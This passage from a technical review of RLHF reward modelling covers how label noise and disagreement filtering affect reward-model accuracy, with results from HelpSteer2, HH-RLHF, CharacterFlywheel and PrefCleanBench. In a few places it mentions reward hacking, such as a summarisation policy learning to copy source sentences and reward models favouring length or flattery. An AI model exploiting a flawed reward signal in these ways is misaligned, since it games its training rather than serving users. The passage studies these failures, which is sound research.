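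When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, where the win rate stayed above one half, but at 50% the trained model did worse than the one it started from. This curve is close to the arithmetic prediction, since labels lose information fastest as their error rate approaches 50%. At any given error rate, the three kinds of noise were about equally harmful.

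The paper's 30-point loss of win rate for ten points of noise therefore applies only near the top of the noise range. The error rates that Gao and colleagues collected from earlier work mostly lie between 20% and 40%, where the value of quality controls could depend on a dataset's starting error rate. A team that cuts its random errors from 40% to 30% should gain much more than one that cuts them from 20% to 10%.

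Gao and colleagues also tried filtering. They computed the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair from the gold scores and discarded pairs that fell below a threshold, which removes the close ones. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the policy consistently, even though it threw away more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the policy worse. With random noise the filter did nothing useful, because clear pairs had as many wrong labels as close ones. (Training with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, or with more dropout, a standard guard against memorising the data, generally failed to help as well.)

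This is encouraging for filtering, but Gao's filter relied on the gold reward model's scores, which no developer has. It also filtered pairs without using their labels, whereas disagreement filtering compares labels from several people and so can catch a random mistake on a pair where one response is clearly better.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested whether the harm from label errors depends on how the reward model learns. Their simulated raters were right with probability sigmoid(β × gap), where β here is the rater's ability. This is the same model as Gao's stochastic rater. Sun, Shen and Ton varied β so that between 5% and 38% of 40,000 labels were wrong. Six language models generated the responses to Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts.

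One experiment compared the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with a classifier that treats each response separately. The classifier learns to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and a gold reward model scored the choice. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors became more common, the classifier's performance fell less, and it overtook Bradley-Terry. A developer with noisy labels can therefore recover some of the lost performance by changing the training objective, without correcting the labels.

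Errors like these should do only moderate harm. A rater who is right with probability sigmoid(β × gap) behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes people do, except that every score is multiplied by β. With enough data, the reward model learns these rescaled scores, which can put every response in the right order even when 38% of the labels are wrong.

### Shifting a rating by one level

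Some datasets record how much better one response is, so an error can change the strength of a preference without reversing it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested both kinds of error on HelpSteer2, whose preference labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a loss function whose boundaries between the seven levels are learned during training.

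Systematic shift noise, the study's term, moves a label one level up or down, while random noise replaces it with a draw from all seven levels. The study corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels and tested the results on RewardBench.

| Labels corrupted | Score with shifts | Score with random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
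| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned boundaries absorb systematic biases, but in their experiment a coin toss decides whether each label moves up or down. A label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, never −1, so a shift can create or break a tie but can't reverse a preference. Raters who reward length would consistently push labels towards the longer response, and the experiment doesn't test that kind of bias.

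Random replacement reverses only some of the labels it replaces. Three of the seven levels lie on the opposite side of zero from any given preference, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties. The 8.6-point loss at that level therefore corresponds to roughly one reversed label in five. The small differences in the shift column are probably training noise, because the reasoning score was 73% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 88% with all of them shifted, and more corruption should not raise the score.

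*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) appears to report the opposite result. Simulated raters who consistently scored up to two points too high or too low did more damage than raters who added random variation of up to three points, and raters who used only part of the scale did the most. The results differ because this study measured how well a model predicted the ratings themselves. A rater who adds two points to every score makes every rating wrong but doesn't change which of two responses scores higher.

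### Flipping the closest pairs and the clearest

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most informative flipping experiments so far. Wu ran them after finding that human raters seldom notice when someone swaps their choice. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and tested them on another 8,552. Under each condition, Wu trained DeBERTa five times and Gemma 2 three times.

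When labels were flipped at random, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level. The average reward margin shrank much sooner, halving at 16% flips for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

The formula predicts that the margin halves at a 25% flip rate for close pairs and at a lower rate for clear ones, so DeBERTa's figure is about as expected. Gemma's margin shrank more slowly than the formula predicts, possibly because the formula assumes a model that fits the observed preferences exactly, which a single pass through the data may not achieve.

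Wu is only partly right to treat the margin as the reward signal and its loss as hidden damage, because a uniformly smaller margin changes no rankings. The model trained with 10% of labels flipped chose differently from the original on 11% of test pairs, which is stronger evidence of damage. Some disagreement would appear between any two training runs, but the figure rose to 20% with 30% of labels flipped and to 44% with 50%.

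The models' scores also depended more on response length as more labels were flipped. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. With 50% flips, the rank correlation was 0.39. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information, so the preference for length must come from the starting model or the training procedure. The more labels are flipped, the less information they contain to override that preference.

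A developer who looks only at accuracy would miss most of this. Wu found that a statistical test comparing one corrupted model with one clean model detected the corruption 64% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped, and every time when 20% were. But a developer with noisy labels has no clean model to compare against.

Wu then flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins in one condition, and on the 30% with the largest margins in the other. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma. DeBERTa's choices differed from the original model's on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. When the pairs with the largest margins were flipped, its choices differed on 23% of test pairs, close to the 20% for random flips at the same rate.

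To test whether worse reward models select worse responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best from sets of up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard for scoring the picks. When that model also made the picks, the gold score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% there was no gain over picking at random.

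The useful result is the steady decline before 50%, at flip rates where accuracy looked good. The zero at 50% is expected, since those labels contain no information. It is also expected that every corrupted model gave rising scores as N grew, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

Wu acknowledges that these models are smaller than production reward models, which typically have 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and that best-of-N is a simplified substitute for full reinforcement learning. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, since Gemma did, but Llama 2's results in the experiments by Shen and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Another weakness is that the gold-standard model was trained on the same pairs as the models it scores. It therefore shares any bias in the original labels, and its scores can only show how far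 the other models drifted from it.

### Why Gao and Wu disagree about the type of error

Gao and colleagues found that the error rate matters but the type of error doesn't. Wu found that errors in certain places do far more harm than random errors at the same rate. These findings mostly agree once the 50% threshold is applied to each pair.

Gao's simulated raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, with either kind of noise. Stochastic noise causes more errors on close pairs, but the error rate approaches 50% without passing it. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so raters still tend to choose the better response. Both kinds of noise make the labels less informative without changing which response is favored, and the amount of information lost depends mainly on the error rate. Wu's targeted flips reverse every label in the selected group and none outside it, so the labels in that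 group consistently favor the worse response.

The two experiments also measured different things. Gao's win rate compares a policy with the model it started from, and a fairly crude improvement is enough to win. Wu compared reward models pair by pair.

That explains how targeted flips can be worse than random ones, but not why flipping the closest pairs was so much worse than flipping the clearest. One would expect the reverse. If a model gives response A a probability p of beating response B, a label for A pushes the margin between their scores up with strength 1 − p, and a label for B pushes it down with strength p. Flipping a label therefore changes the push by exactly 1 on any pair. But the responses in a clear pair differ more in whatever makes a response good, so a wrong push there should distort the scores more. If true margins follow a bell curve, the closest 30% of pairs contain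 about 7% of the total margin and the clearest 30% contain 58%. Reversing the clearest pairs should then have outweighed all the rest.

Wu suggests that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs. This holds for correct labels late in training, when the model already predicts the clear pairs with high confidence and their labels barely change it. Flipped labels are an exception because they change the model most on the pairs where its confidence was highest.

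Other experiments suggest that models learn little from pairs of responses that are close in quality. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), DPO on pairs with small reward margins gave a Llama model a length-adjusted win rate of 34.6%, well below the result with wider margins. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on pairs made of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and these models often failed to select better responses.

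Wu's result may depend on how the pairs were ranked, but the paper doesn't specify which model's margins it used, or whether a margin counted as small when that model preferred the rejected response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by the average difference between the chosen and the rejected response, judged that most labels in the lowest 10% were wrong, and found that flipping them reduced the harm. If Wu's lowest-margin pairs were also mostly mislabelled, flipping them should have improved the reward model; if they were near-ties, flipping them should have had little effect. The result appeared in both of Wu's models, so it isn't an accident of one training run, but it needs repeating with the ranking method specified before anyone bases a labelling policy on it.

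Raters would need a shared bias to produce Wu's worst case, in which they get nearly every close pair wrong. Raters who simply can't tell two responses apart are right about half the time, so their labels are closer to Gao's stochastic noise. In the example with length, a bias worth 0.8 reverses the preference whenever the better response is shorter and its true advantage is below 0.8, but leaves clearer pairs in the right order. Systematic errors are therefore most likely to reverse preferences in close pairs, which is a good reason to worry about those pairs even if Wu's experiment doesn't settle how much damage follows.

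### Injected errors and the errors already there

Researchers usually flip labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and presents it as a model of human annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory." Random flips are a reasonable model of a rater who clicks the wrong button, but they don't imitate a rater with different tastes, who will repeatedly disagree with the majority in the same direction. Xu and colleagues reject the assumption that errors are unrelated to content, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise argues that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement.

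The experiments on human data also start from labels that are already partly wrong. From the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, but that looks low. If independent errors caused all the disagreement, and both groups made them equally often, the figure would be about 25%. (It would be lower if some of the disagreement reflects taste.)

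Flipping labels at random in such a dataset corrects some that were wrong. If 25% are wrong at the start, flipping 10% leaves 30% wrong, and flipping 30% leaves 40% wrong. The condition that Wu and Shen call 30% noise may therefore be closer to 40%, near the point where the performance of Gao's policies began to fall quickly. Gao's percentages don't need this correction because the gold reward model defines which labels are right.

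Errors in the test labels also hide part of the damage. If a quarter of these labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model with true accuracy a will score 0.25 + 0.5a. Each point lost on the test then corresponds to two points of true accuracy, so Wu's drop of 0.9 points at a 10% flip rate would be a true drop of 1.8 points.

Random flipping cannot measure the harm done by systematic errors in the original labels, because those errors are present in every condition, including the one used as the clean baseline. A reward model that favors flattery because its raters did would appear undamaged in Wu's and Shen's experiments. Gao and Sun avoid human errors by treating a gold reward model's preferences as correct, but then any bias in that model also counts as correct.

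Flipping labels keeps the number of pairs constant, but filtering out errors also discards pairs, so its effect is not simply the reverse. On close pairs, cutting random errors from 25% to 15% helps about as much as doubling the data (0.7² / 0.5² = 1.96). A filter that achieves this by discarding a tenth of the pairs is well worth using, but one that discards more than half leaves the reward model slightly worse, even if it removes no useful dissent.

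## Reward models trained with and without disagreement filtering

A team can measure how a filter affects a reward model by training one model on the filtered labels and another on all the labels. Few teams have published this comparison for human labels. In the comparisons they published, filtering changed accuracy by less than two points, even when kappa nearly doubled or agreement became perfect.

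### How HelpSteer2 raised its kappa

NVIDIA built HelpSteer2 with about 1,000 raters, who scored responses from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes. Wang and colleagues computed weighted kappa at three stages.

| Attribute | First labels | After guidelines, reviews and removals | After dropping contested items | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
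| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

The second stage combined several controls. The team and its vendor settled unclear cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. They collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three closest to one another. Each rating went through at least two human reviews, and the vendor discarded work from raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. For the last stage, the team dropped a prompt if the helpfulness scores for either response were more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples.

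Clearer guidelines can make later labels more accurate by helping raters understand the question. Reviewers can also correct mistakes they catch. Keeping the closest ratings, removing raters and dropping contested items only select among existing labels. This may make the remaining labels more accurate on average, but it doesn't improve any individual label.

The last stage clearly raised agreement through selection. The cutoff applied only to helpfulness, and kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which follows helpfulness closely. It rose by 0.04 for coherence and by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If raters had scored most of the dropped items carelessly, agreement should have risen noticeably on all five attributes.

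The earlier and larger rise is harder to attribute. Kappa rose by 0.12 to 0.24 on every attribute. Clearer guidelines should have this effect, but removing raters who disagree with others could too.

The team and the vendor discarded about half of all annotations. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, so keeping three ratings per sample and then dropping a tenth of the samples would have removed only about a fifth of the annotations. The vendor's reviews and removals probably account for most of the other discarded annotations, and no experiment tests their effect on the reward model.

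The closest thing to a test is a comparison of HelpSteer2 with the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one rater per response. A Llama 3 reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on HelpSteer. But the prompts and the models that wrote the responses also changed between the two datasets. On the older preference test sets, the HelpSteer model scored slightly higher, 67.7% to 66.5%.

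### The HelpSteer2-Preference ablation

The same team ran a proper test on HelpSteer2-Preference, for which raters compared two responses directly on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three were more than two points apart. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three ratings and rounded to a whole number. They then dropped another 22% of the pairs because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 of about 10,000. Kappa had risen from 0.489 to 0.843 before this last step, and rose to 0.878 after it.

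Together, these rules leave only pairs on which all the kept raters prefer the same response. Two raters who prefer the same response are never more than two points apart, so a wider gap means that the raters disagree about which response is better. The cutoff allows such disagreement only between ratings of −1 and +1, and three such ratings always average to zero after rounding, so the rules remove those pairs too. Kappa stays below 1 only because the kept raters differ on how much better the preferred response is.

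With graded ratings, keeping only the three closest ratings can also reverse a label. Suppose two raters give −3 and three give +1. The average of all five is −0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the first response. Dropping the two −3 ratings leaves an average of +1, a slight preference for the second. NVIDIA's guidelines told raters to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, so the two dropped raters may be the ones who noticed a factual mistake.

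The team then retrained the reward model without parts of the filter. In one version they restored the contested pairs, and in another they also used all the ratings instead of the closest three.

| Training labels | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully filtered | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Contested pairs restored | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
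| All ratings used as well | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

On RewardBench, the model trained with the full filter is ahead by 1.4 points overall. Most of that lead comes from Chat Hard, where it gains 3.5 points, or about 16 of 456 items. This is good evidence for filtering, because Chat Hard consists of close and misleading pairs, and the score there should have fallen if filtering had left only easy contrasts, as Gooding and Mansoor feared. However, GPT-4 supplied some of the section's labels, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences. The model trained on all the ratings did best on Chat, but it beat the filtered model by only about two items.

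The exact size of the gain is uncertain. For each version, the team tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score. They searched the same way for every version, but choosing checkpoints by their test scores makes each reported score partly a matter of luck. The fully filtered model probably benefited more from this luck, because the team chose it as the baseline after it had already beaten several other designs on RewardBench.

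Wang and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds, but one of their checks gives a rough idea of how much scores vary. They retrained the fully filtered model without 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, a trivial share of the data, and its score fell 0.4 points to 93.3. That drop is as large as the effect of using all the ratings. Using 93.3 as the filtered model's score reduces the advantage of filtering to 0.6 points over restoring the contested pairs and 1.0 over also using all the ratings.

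Restoring the contested pairs also lowered the score more than their number would suggest. There were about 1,000 of them, compared with 6,766 pairs in the filtered training set. Even if their labels were random, adding them should do about as much harm as losing an eighth of the clean data. The training loss reduced their influence further, because it multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, and when raters disagree about which response is better, the average strength can't exceed 2. Ties have no weight under this loss, so the experiment couldn't have detected any effect of dropping them. The weighted loss itself improved the score about as much as filtering did. Replacing it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same filtered data lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7.

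RewardBench is a weak test at this level. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that gains from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently carry over to seven newer benchmarks. NVIDIA's team had stopped using RewardBench by 2025. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the right and wrong answers to RewardBench's mathematics prompts are formatted differently, so a model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. That makes the 1.7-point gain in reasoning hard to interpret. NVIDIA did not train a policy with any of the less filtered reward models, so the ablation can't show whether users would notice a difference.

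### Unanimous pairs or one label each

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a simpler experiment from the development of a commercial chatbot that plays user-created characters. Three raters independently compared pairs of responses from user traffic on how engaging they were. The developers then trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only those for pairs on which all three raters agreed, all labels including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

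They trained two kinds of reward model, pointwise and pairwise, and tested each on randomly chosen single labels and on unanimous pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single test labels | Pointwise, unanimous test pairs | Pairwise, single test labels | Pairwise, unanimous test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
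| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

On unanimous test pairs, reward models trained on the three versions of the labels score within 0.8 points of one another, and filtering gives neither kind of model a reliable advantage. The version with one random label would cost a third as much to collect, because finding the unanimous pairs requires paying three raters for every pair. The unanimous set did as well with fewer pairs, so the contested pairs seem to have added little information, though they did no visible harm.

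Filtering the test set changed the results far more than filtering the training set. The same reward models scored 10 to 12 points higher on unanimous pairs than on single labels, and training produced a clear improvement only on the unanimous pairs. The developers conclude that tests with single labels are too noisy to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. That is a good reason to pay for several labels per test pair. But unanimous pairs are easier, so a model could improve on them and be no better on harder ones.

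The developers warn that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They themselves used only examples on which several reviewers agreed to teach the chatbot when to offer an image without being asked. Their results are therefore most relevant to judgements of taste, where it is hardest to argue that a dissenting label is wrong.

### Agreement levels in sets of equal size

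Filtering changes both the mix and the number of comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor separated these effects by building four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the OpenAI summarisation data. One set had the highest agreement available, one had the lowest, one reproduced the range of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

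The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on the test set and learned fastest. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. This is unsurprising, because the majority label is weak evidence of which summary is better when votes are almost evenly split.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. They measured agreement with Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The experts had rated coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance (whether the summary selects the important points).

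| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On average, the mixed set did no better than the highest-agreement set, and the random sample beat both. The highest-agreement set gave the best results for factual consistency, as one would expect if raters agree most readily about plain mistakes. The mixed set did better on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge by a rule. This suggests that a developer who keeps only the comparisons raters agree on may get a reward model that is good at spotting errors but worse at judging how well a summary selects and organises its material.

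However, the random and mixed sets contained a similar spread of agreement, as the study acknowledges, and their models still differed by 0.34 on consistency. If models trained on such similar samples can differ that much, the difference of 0.2 on coherence between the mixed and highest-agreement sets is weak evidence that a mixture is better, and confirming it would take more training runs. The experiment does show convincingly that evenly split comparisons are bad training data on their own.

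The downstream result has a similar problem. The researchers used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy and scored the policy's summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The mixed set gave the highest scores before the policy overfitted, while the highest-agreement set produced no improvement on two of the three ROUGE measures. But a higher ROUGE score is poor evidence that people would prefer the policy, because Stiennon and colleagues had found that people preferred summaries from a policy trained on a reward model to summaries chosen for high ROUGE.

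A recent experiment in content moderation also controlled for the number of examples. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) used 5,536 English and Spanish social media posts, each labelled as sexist or not by six raters. They turned each post into a preference pair, with the majority's label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one, then trained GPT-4o on the pairs with DPO. They selected pairs by ranking them on a score weighted 80% towards rater agreement and 20% towards another language model's confidence when rating each word's relevance to sexism.

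| Training pairs | Number | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Split three to three | 665 | 0.653 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Highest-ranked half | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Highest-ranked 30% | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In the last two rows, the selected data matches the full dataset with 70% less data. The selection had little to do with this, because the difference between the random half and the selected half is well within the margin of error for 692 test posts. On two smaller models, random samples of 30% also did as well as the highest-ranked 30%.

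Training only on posts that split raters evenly made GPT-4o worse than it was before training, just as the lowest-agreement summaries produced the worst reward model. Yet the full dataset did as well as any selection from it, even though those same 665 posts made up 12% of it. A small share of uninformative labels evidently does little damage when the rest are reliable. This was a binary classification task, so the result may not carry over to preferences between long responses.

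Removing whole raters might be more useful than removing pairs, because one careless rater can produce many bad labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tested this with simulated users. Keeping the 80% whom the method judged most attentive raised the average reward of a policy trained with DPO by over 10%, compared with training on everyone. However, the simulated users differed in attention by design, and a reward model played the fully attentive user. The result shows that removing careless raters helps if the method can identify them, but not how often people who look careless in real data are paying attention and have different tastes.

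### Agreement gained and accuracy gained

The studies use different statistics, so there is no common rate for converting gains in agreement into gains in accuracy. Comparing them still gives a rough idea of how large the gains are.

| Study | Change in the labels | Agreement | Reward model or classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | All ratings to fully filtered | Kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 | RewardBench from 92.3 to 93.7 |
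| *CharacterFlywheel* | One random label to unanimous pairs | Becomes 100% | Accuracy on unanimous pairs from 71.0% to 70.9% (pointwise) and from 72.5% to 72.9% (pairwise) |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Random set to highest-agreement set | Rises | Average correlation with experts from 0.63 to 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, RA-DPO | Random half to highest-ranked half | Rises, with most pairs unanimous | F1 from 0.814 to 0.819 |

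Only NVIDIA's result favors filtering by more than a trivial amount. One explanation is that its raters judged general questions, many of which have wrong answers, while the chatbot's raters judged how engaging a response was. The other is luck, given how NVIDIA chose its checkpoints. Testing which is right would require several training runs on HelpSteer2-Preference and a fresh benchmark. That is little compute by the field's standards, since one of these reward models took about eight hours to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

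HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 40,000 samples from over 6,400 raters and would have been a good dataset for the test. Wang and colleagues applied the same filters as before and reached a kappa of 0.890, but they did not publish a comparison with unfiltered labels. They trained separate reward models on parts of the dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies the length and formatting of both.

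| Training subset | Kappa | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.897 | 73.5 |
| General | 0.896 | 77.1 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.894 | 78.4 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 82.4 |

The ranking by score is the exact reverse of the ranking by agreement. The kappas are too close together, and the subsets differ too much in other ways, to conclude that disagreement helps. But the comparison illustrates how a developer who relies on kappa can miss a mismatch between the labels and the benchmark. Raters for the code subset agreed very well, but they were told to reward helpful comments and good coding style as well as correct code, so they agreed partly about qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Its code items depend only on correctness. The model trained on these labels scored 65.5 on code, below the 68.5 of the model trained on science and mathematics.

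A reward model trained on the three English subsets was also more easily misled by length than the multilingual model. It chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English subsets had higher agreement, so a developer could not have predicted this difference from the kappas.

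### Giving raters more information

A developer can try to help raters label correctly instead of removing labels that look wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this at Skywork, a Chinese AI company, while building a large preference dataset. They had the same raters check three subsets of existing preference pairs, giving them more help with each subset. They then used each subset to retrain a reward model that initially averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

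| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| A description of the task and guidance written for that pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines and other language models as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the guidance, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from a good response. Raters with the full set of tools had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult strong models on other questions, but had to make the decision themselves.

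The subsets contained different pairs, so the team first trained a reward model on each and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from ordinary labelling is therefore indistinguishable from no gain. The 3.2-point gain is more than five times the 0.6-point difference. It is also more than twice the highest estimate for NVIDIA's filter, although the two teams used different benchmarks.

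This is the best evidence among these experiments that a quality control can make reward models more accurate. The control doesn't depend on raters agreeing with one another, and it can correct mistakes they would otherwise all share. For example, three raters who don't know a date may all accept the same wrong one unless they look it up.

The experiment has weaknesses. Looking things up takes time, so a fair comparison would let the raters with fewer tools use the same budget to label more pairs. Raters who consulted language models may also have absorbed the models' preferences, which would raise scores on any benchmark labeled by similar models, whether or not people share those preferences. Several of the benchmarks test factual or technical correctness, where search and running code should help most.

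Some people take OpenAI's early summarisation work as further evidence that supervising raters more closely helps. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human preferences and found that their raters often disagreed with the researchers. The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the policy learned to copy, producing summaries that the raters considered good but the researchers considered fairly poor.

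For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with raters. They trained the raters with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept checking the raters' choices against their own. On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, plus or minus four points). People preferred summaries from a resulting policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples.

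Better supervision of raters may well have contributed, but the second project also used much larger models, collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, and changed the training algorithm. Nobody trained the new models on labels from less closely supervised raters, so it is unknown how much the controls contributed. The raters who judged the finished summaries had also learned the researchers' standard, which favored a policy trained on that standard.

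## Automatic cleaning of published preference datasets

Developers can use models to search a published dataset for labels that look wrong, even though they can't retrain its raters or ask them what they meant. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) puts the cost of having GPT-4o check all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF at only about $350. Cleaning helps some datasets a great deal and others hardly at all, and part of the measured gain may only show that the trained model has learned to favor the same responses as the model that filtered the data.

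### Finding suspect labels

The simplest method uses a language model as a judge to score both responses. If the rejected response scores higher, the label is suspect.

A second method needs no outside judge. The developer trains several reward models on the dataset itself and averages their reward margins for each pair. A negative average means that the models still score the rejected response higher, even after training on that pair's label. The label conflicts with what the models learned from the rest of the data. It may be a mistake or an exception that the models haven't learned yet.

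Filtering out the pairs that a reward model gets wrong can strengthen biases such as a preference for longer answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs where readers preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. A filter that deleted the pairs this model got wrong would remove 18% of the first group and 43% of the second, so the remaining data would favor length more than the readers did. Accuracy on the second group kept rising with more training, so a filter built from an early model would delete more of those pairs than one built later.

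The third method is a vote among existing reward models. A label is suspect if more than half of the models, or in a stricter version all of them, prefer the rejected response. As with human raters, agreement is weaker evidence when the voters aren't independent, and Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### Removing or flipping

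Once a filter has flagged a pair, the developer can remove it or flip its label. The better choice depends on how many of the flagged labels are wrong.

Suppose a filter flags a quarter of the pairs, and 90% of the other labels are right. A rough measure of how clearly a dataset shows the right preferences is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. By this measure, the developer should:

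- keep the flagged pairs as they are if more than 69% of their labels are right
- flip them if fewer than 31% are right
- remove them if the share is in between.

When the other labels are less accurate, the filter can be less accurate too and flipping will still beat removal. If only 72% of the other labels are right, flipping beats removal once fewer than 40% of the flagged labels are right. A filter can therefore be accurate enough to justify removing the labels it flags but not flipping them.

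### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Eight of the methods either remove or flip the pairs flagged by one of four tests: a GPT-4o judge, the average margin of eight models trained on the dataset, a unanimous vote of six public reward models, or a majority vote of the same six.

The other five clean the data without assessing which response is better. Two keep only about 6,000 prompts, chosen because they are complex or cover varied topics. Three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response, and remove or flip pairs on that basis.

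For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO. A gold reward model from outside the committee scored the trained model's responses.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
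| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward margin, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward margin, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
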